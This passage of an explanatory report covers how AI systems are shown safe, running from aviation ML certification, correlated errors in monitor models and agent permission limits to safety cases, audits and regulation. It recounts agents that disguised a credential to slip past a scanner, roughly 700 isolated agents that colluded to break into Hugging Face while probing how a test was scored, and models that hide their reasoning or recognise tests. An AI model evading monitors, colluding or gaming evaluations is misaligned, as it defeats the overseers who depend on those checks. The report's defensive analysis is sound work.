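SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) would give both authorities a common process. Its first issue will cover only fixed networks trained on labelled examples. Developers cannot use it above level C, so it excludes networks whose errors could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. EASA's early guidance has the same limit, so a network that flies an airliner by itself is well outside what either document allows.

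The standard has also taken longer than planned. The committee received about 1,800 comments on a ballot that ended in April 2025, and then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 now aims to publish the standard by the end of the year, and a study of the gaps concerning reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, by mid-2027. Most current language models have had some of this training, so the first issue wouldn't cover them even for a minor function.

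In June 2026 EASA published a draft of issue 3 of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. But guidance on a technique does not guarantee a method that works. A US government report published the same month, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), says it is still uncertain how to certify machine learning with confidence in areas such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

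The authorities also disagree about what counts as good evidence. The FAA is concerned that ARP6983/ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Ladkin had a similar complaint about ordinary software.

Neither authority treats a monitor as a way to avoid these requirements. A developer cannot assign a network a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. However, EASA is exploring run-time monitors as one way to meet the requirements. Where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

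EASA's conference paper similarly says that an AI tool people use on the ground may not need approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. This approach would suit a model that writes programs with proofs attached, but not one whose advice a busy pharmacist only skims.

### Asking a second model

When nobody can write an exact rule for a monitor, as with medical advice, developers often use another language model as the monitor. They can also ask three models the same question and accept the majority answer. Both methods, like the two airspeed channels, work much better if the models fail independently.

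Software engineers had the same idea decades ago. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer uses the result that most of the programs agree on. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this would help if each of three programs failed once in a million runs. If the failures were independent, at least two programs would fail together in about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures were not independent, the chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent.

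In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on the same million inputs, and the average version failed on about 700. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Butler and Finelli say later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result, although there was some debate about whether such experiments were credible.

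The programs failed together partly because some inputs were harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. The chance that one version fails is the average of θ over all inputs. The chance that two versions both fail is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what the figure would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the true figure is higher, even if the programmers never spoke to one another.

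Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is confusing enough that a language model gets it wrong half the time, and models get all the others right. Each model then makes one error in 2,000 prescriptions. Two models would both be wrong once in 4,000 prescriptions, because both make errors only on the confusing ones. That is a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent, when both would be wrong once in 4 million.

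Developers may not notice in testing that two programs fail together more often than expected. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so testers who assume the failures are independent expect both to fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, they could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

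Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers did, because companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

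These results are a warning for anyone who relies on a vote among models, because two that agree on a wrong answer can outvote a third that is right. They don't directly show how often a monitor would miss another model's harmful actions, since spotting a mistake can be easier than avoiding one. To measure how often that happens, a developer would have to give the monitor real examples of the other model's errors.

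It makes sense to choose layers that work in different ways. A second language model might pass the pharmacy's "once a day" labels for methotrexate, but a short program that looks up each drug in a list of weekly medicines would catch every one if methotrexate was on the list. The second model might still catch mistakes the list doesn't cover, such as dangerous advice about stopping steroids.

### Limiting what an agent can do

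An AI agent can take actions as well as write text, and developers can restrict those actions by limiting its access. Suppose a hospital gives the agent that orders its supplies a prepaid card with £500 on it. If the bank enforces the limit, the agent cannot spend more than £500, whatever its weights contain. This is safety by design for one kind of harm, because the hospital can work out the largest possible financial loss in advance. But the card doesn't control what the agent buys, and £50 spent on the wrong drug could do more harm than wasting the full £500.

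Agents also have an advantage over aircraft because developers can usually stop them mid-task. For example, a developer can hold every email for ten minutes or require a person to approve each payment. But stopping is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving patient records may leave some of them missing from both systems, and stopping an agent can't take back a confidential email that someone has already read. Approval also requires a person with enough time and knowledge to make a real decision. EASA says that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

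General-purpose agents are harder to limit because their tasks are varied. EASA suggests that regulators ask what a system should *not* be used for. The hospital can answer this for its ordering agent, but the developer of an agent that will do almost anything on a computer can't list every misuse. Many actions are also harmful only in some contexts. Deleting a file might be routine maintenance or destroy the only copy of a patient's scan.

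Permissions that seem reasonable alone can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read patient records and send emails can leak the records. The hospital can prevent this by removing either permission, but then the agent can't email patients about their test results. Each new permission makes the agent useful for more tasks but also makes its worst possible mistake harder to work out.

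The other difference from aircraft is that an agent may act against its limits, whereas terrain doesn't react to an aircraft's terrain monitor. An agent often writes the text that its monitor reads, and OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. A monitor should therefore use records that the agent can't change, such as the network's own log of connections. A computer that the agent can't control should enforce the limits. If an agent gained control of a machine that ran both the monitor and the log, it could disable two layers at once.

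In December 2025, OpenAI described its strategy for models with potentially high cybersecurity risk as a "layered safety stack", according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. Its plans included training models to respond safely to harmful requests and consulting a group of outside security experts.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the following month. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

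Limits on individual agents give little protection if the agents can cooperate. Seven hundred agents, each with a card limited to £500, could spend £350,000 between them. Communication also makes failures less independent, because one agent that finds a weakness can tell the rest.

OpenAI had a safe state to fall back to, since it could shut the agents down, but it first had to know that something was wrong. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week, so a shutdown could no longer stop it, although detecting an attack that late can still help prevent another.

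The incident also happened during a test, before OpenAI had released the model, so safeguards on a public product, such as filters on what users ask, would have made no difference. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* draws the lesson that the risks of developing and testing models inside a company grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During that time it strengthened its research environments, had people attack them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company tightened network access, permissions and sandboxing (running software in an environment closed off from other systems).

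OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. This departs from pure run-time assurance, in which engineers don't need to trust the complex controller. Very capable agents may find weaknesses in a barrier that its designers missed, so a developer also needs reasons to think that the agents won't look for them. Those reasons have to come from tests and interpretability, both of which have gaps.

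An easier option for the hospital is to put the same limits around a less capable model, because ordering supplies doesn't require an agent that can break into computer networks.

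## How do developers argue that a model is safe for a given use?

Developers can make a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable in a particular use. It can combine test results, safeguards and knowledge of the model's internals. For a model that only drafts instructions for a pharmacist to check, a developer and a hospital can make a fairly strong case without interpreting the weights. If they give the same model tools and internet access and stop supervising it, most of that case no longer holds.

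### The parts of a safety case

A safety case makes a claim, states the context in which the claim holds, and supports it with an argument and evidence. A good one also lists the doubts that could defeat it. A very short case for a hospital's drug pump might be:

- **Claim:** The pump never delivers more than 20 millilitres an hour.
- **Context:** Nurses use it with the maker's own tubing, for drugs that are safe at that rate.
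- **Argument:** A valve after the motor limits the flow, even if the motor runs too fast.
- **Evidence:** Engineers ran the motor at full speed with 500 valves, and every valve kept the flow below the limit.
- **Doubt:** A nurse might fit wider tubing. The maker therefore shaped the connector so that other tubing doesn't fit.

Without the argument in a safety case, a reader couldn't tell why a test of valves matters to patients. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough, so listing the standards its developer followed is not sufficient. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

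Feakins and colleagues trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In many other industries, companies showed that their systems were safe mainly by following design rules. After a series of accidents, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining its system as a whole. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Britain then made offshore operators write safety cases. Engineers now often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in one common style.

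### Can't, won't, or won't be able to

People who write safety cases for AI rely mainly on three arguments.

| Argument | Evidence it needs | Possible without interpreting the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to cause the harm | Tests that bring out its full ability, for every known route to the harm | Yes, unless the model hides its ability |
| Safeguards prevent the harm | Attacks on the safeguards by skilled people and by the model itself | Yes, if the safeguards withstand everything the model can do |
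| The model won't try to cause the harm | Evidence of how it acts when it believes nobody is checking | Only weakly |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a safety case based on a model's lack of ability. In it, the developer claims that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To support this, the developer argues that the model stays below several capability limits chosen with the help of experts. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once that allowance is used up, the developer has to write a new case.

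The evidence in this sketch doesn't measure anything as rare as one in 10 million. Tests can show that a model fails at a task, but only expert judgement can turn that result into a yearly probability. The sketch is an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sound.

Developers need the argument from safeguards once a model might be able to do the harm. If the model might also defeat the safeguards, they have to argue that it won't try. In 2024 Anthropic sketched three ways to make a case for models that may be able to cause a catastrophe, hide their abilities in tests and undermine the monitoring around them. One sketch uses interpretability:

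1. Researchers learn a dictionary of features for every layer of the model, and pick out those linked with deception, secret aims or harmful plans.
2. Software watches these features while the model works, and ends the session if a very worrying one becomes active. If that happens more than a handful of times, the company goes back to a weaker model.
3. To check the method, researchers try it on three models that colleagues have deliberately trained to misbehave. The features must become active every time these models misbehave, and switching the features off must stop the misbehaviour.
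4. The company never uses the features in training, so training can't teach the model to avoid them.

All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic thought that none of its three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. The third step would be hard to pass because Anthropic's July 2026 study located only part of the mechanism behind a model's trained honesty.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of what a model won't do, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Developers also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this check may be getting less reliable. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. Axios doesn't name its sources, so this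 is weak evidence.

### A safety case for the pharmacy

Suppose the hospital pharmacy simplifies the job it gives its language model. An ordinary program now copies the drug, dose and frequency from the prescription onto the label. The model writes only the advice below them, such as what to avoid and when to stop. A pharmacist still approves each of the 200 drafts a day. With invented figures, the safety case might be:

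- **Context:** One fixed version of the model drafts advice for patients at one hospital. It receives a prescription and the patient's record, and returns text. It has no tools and no internet connection.
- **Claim:** Dangerous instructions from this system reach no more than about one patient in 100,000.
  - **The drug, dose and frequency on the label match the prescription.** Evidence: a proof that the program copies them unchanged.
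  - **The model writes dangerous advice in fewer than one draft in 3,300.** Evidence: for 50 days, the model drafted advice for every new prescription while pharmacists wrote the instructions that patients received. Reviewers found nothing dangerous in its 10,000 drafts.
  - **The pharmacist misses fewer than one dangerous draft in 30.** Evidence: the hospital slipped 200 dangerous drafts into her work, and she missed two.
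  - **The model can't harm patients in any other way.** Evidence: its only output is text on the pharmacist's screen.

By the 3/*n* bound, 10,000 drafts without an error give 95 per cent confidence that the model's error rate is below one in 3,300. The pharmacist's rate of missed errors is below about one in 32, with the same confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives roughly one in 100,000. Each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold.

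This case doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights. It also avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests, because the model receives real prescriptions in the trial, with no sign of whether a patient will read the result. The model might still change its behaviour after a certain date or when a certain word appears in a record, and then the pharmacist would be the main protection.

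The hospital should also record other doubts and what it will do about them:

- **The reviewers may have missed errors in the trial.** If they catch only four in five, the limit rises to one in 80,000, and the hospital needs 12,500 clean drafts instead of 10,000.
- **The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.** If the pharmacist misses one real error in five, the limit rises to about one in 17,000, or one dangerous set of instructions every 12 weeks.
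- **She may check less carefully after months of good drafts.** The hospital can keep planting errors and stop using the model if she starts to miss more.
- **The supplier may replace the model.** The case then lapses until the hospital repeats the trial.

The second doubt might lead a cautious reviewer to reject the case. But she could say exactly which number she doubted, and the hospital could collect real errors from earlier versions of the model and measure how many the pharmacist catches.

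### The same model with tools and the internet

Now suppose the hospital lets the same model search the web, email patients, order medicines and edit records, and nobody checks its work. The weights and the trial results haven't changed, but the case has:

| Step in the case | With tools and no supervision |
|---|---|
| Stated conditions of use | Web pages and incoming emails can contain anything, including an attacker's instructions |
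| The dose matches the prescription | Still true of the printed label, but the model can email the patient a different dose |
| Dangerous advice in fewer than one draft in 3,300 | Still true of drafts like those in the trial, but not of emails, orders or tasks that last for hours |
| The pharmacist catches most errors | No pharmacist sees them |
| The model can't do harm in any other way | False, because it can send, buy and delete things |

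Removing the pharmacist would by itself invalidate the safety claim. Even if the model only wrote advice, the hospital could not rule out a dangerous set of instructions as often as once every 17 days. If the model could also use tools, the number of bad drafts would no longer measure the harm, because one mistaken email could go to every patient at once.

The developer could try to replace the failed steps. Even if tests showed that the model lacks the skill to break into a computer network, it could still send a patient's record to the wrong address, which takes no skill. A new trial in which the model emailed real patients would expose them to that risk, so testers would need a simulated hospital, which the model might recognise as a simulation. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. And if attackers can email the model, its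 failure rate depends on how hard they try to make it fail.

Safeguards would work better. The hospital could limit the model to a fixed library of drug references and hold every email and order until a pharmacist approves it. But each of these measures restores part of the supervised arrangement. If the hospital insists on broad access and no supervision, the developer has to argue that the model can be trusted, and nobody has a way to show this to a standard anywhere near one in 100,000.

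### OpenAI's guidelines

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It would like these documents to be full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". Its reason is that new and complex behaviour emerges each time models become more capable.

The guidelines cover alignment training (which aims to make models act as their developers intend), containment and monitoring. They propose hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach it to write reasoning that scores well. They also propose that companies track whether models recognise tests, and set a level of test recognition at which further progress must stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply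 only to training. A safety case that followed them would not show that a finished model was safe to use in a hospital.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (roughly, "OpenAI issues safety rules for AI training"), describes how OpenAI wants staff to challenge these arguments. Someone from another team looks for flaws and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all affected training at once if someone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw.

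OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had begun to use safety cases by 18 November. A model now must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls around the model. The hospital met the same difficulty, because containment helps least in the uses that need the most trust.

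### Is the case written to reach a wanted conclusion?

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice. Most published safety cases for AI concern the decision to release a finished model. In effect, they argue that the model is safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

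They want developers to identify hazards before training, record what they did about each, and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the model. In their example, a developer worries that a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse requests for such help and adds further safeguards. Someone then has to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

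OpenAI requires the argument to come before further training, which addresses part of this criticism. Making the argument earlier would help developers catch avoidable mistakes, but it wouldn't give them an aircraft engineer's knowledge of how each decision affects the result. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for advanced AI.

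A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork, which safety engineers call "paper safety", and missed the fire hazard.

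Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to safety cases written at the end. This is a fair defence of the method, but a company that wants to release a model still has a motive to leave its safety case until the end. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

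Companies also seem unlikely to produce very strong safety cases for their most capable models. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is hiding harmful aims, and wants to reduce that to one in 1,000. It needs evidence about 110 times as likely to come from an honest model as from a deceptive one. If a deceptive model would pass the company's tests half the time, a clean result is only twice as likely from an honest model, and the estimate falls to about 5 per cent. More tests of the same kind would add little evidence, because a model that recognised some of them as tests would probably recognise the rest.

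A company that can't make a convincing safety case for a model may release it anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to slowing down. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had found a problem, but a company that took safety cases seriously would also hold back a model when tests had found nothing and the argument for its safety was still too weak.

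Dissent reports and vetoes should make it harder for a company to argue towards the conclusion it wants, though the people who hold the vetoes also work for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's full list of measures would be a great improvement but would not be enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that arguments based on a list of risks will miss any risk that nobody thought of.

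### Who reviews the argument?

An outside reviewer has less reason to want the model released than its developer does. In September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI's version, which it announced in November, is narrower. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess the questions that an argument from trust depends on: whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

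Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove material because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of review and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

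In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal system with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper says the top two levels aren't feasible yet. It also proposes that an audit's findings expire when its assumptions no longer hold, as the pharmacy's case does when the supplier replaces the model. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, which would gain from more audits. Still, audits would help outsiders, who now have to take many of a company's claims on trust. An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests properly and reported them honestly, but can't fill gaps in the evidence where nobody knows how to test for something.

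The US government has also begun to test models before release. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, argues that a programme President Trump set up in June 2026 is not voluntary in practice. The government had already withdrawn public access to one Anthropic model and asked OpenAI to restrict one of its models. The commentary says that nobody, including the government, knows what a company must show to get approval. Without a standard, a developer doesn't know what claim its safety case has to support.

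California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part. They have to report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to give the regulator the closest thing to a safety case in either system, a report on each such model that explains why its risks are acceptable.

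In May OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how it meets both sets of requirements. It covers released models and, in OpenAI's description, some internal models that might get around the company's oversight. In September OpenAI went further and asked for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). For now, neither California nor the EU requires a regulator to accept a developer's argument before a general-purpose model is released, whereas an aircraft maker can't deliver a new airliner until the regulator has approved its design.
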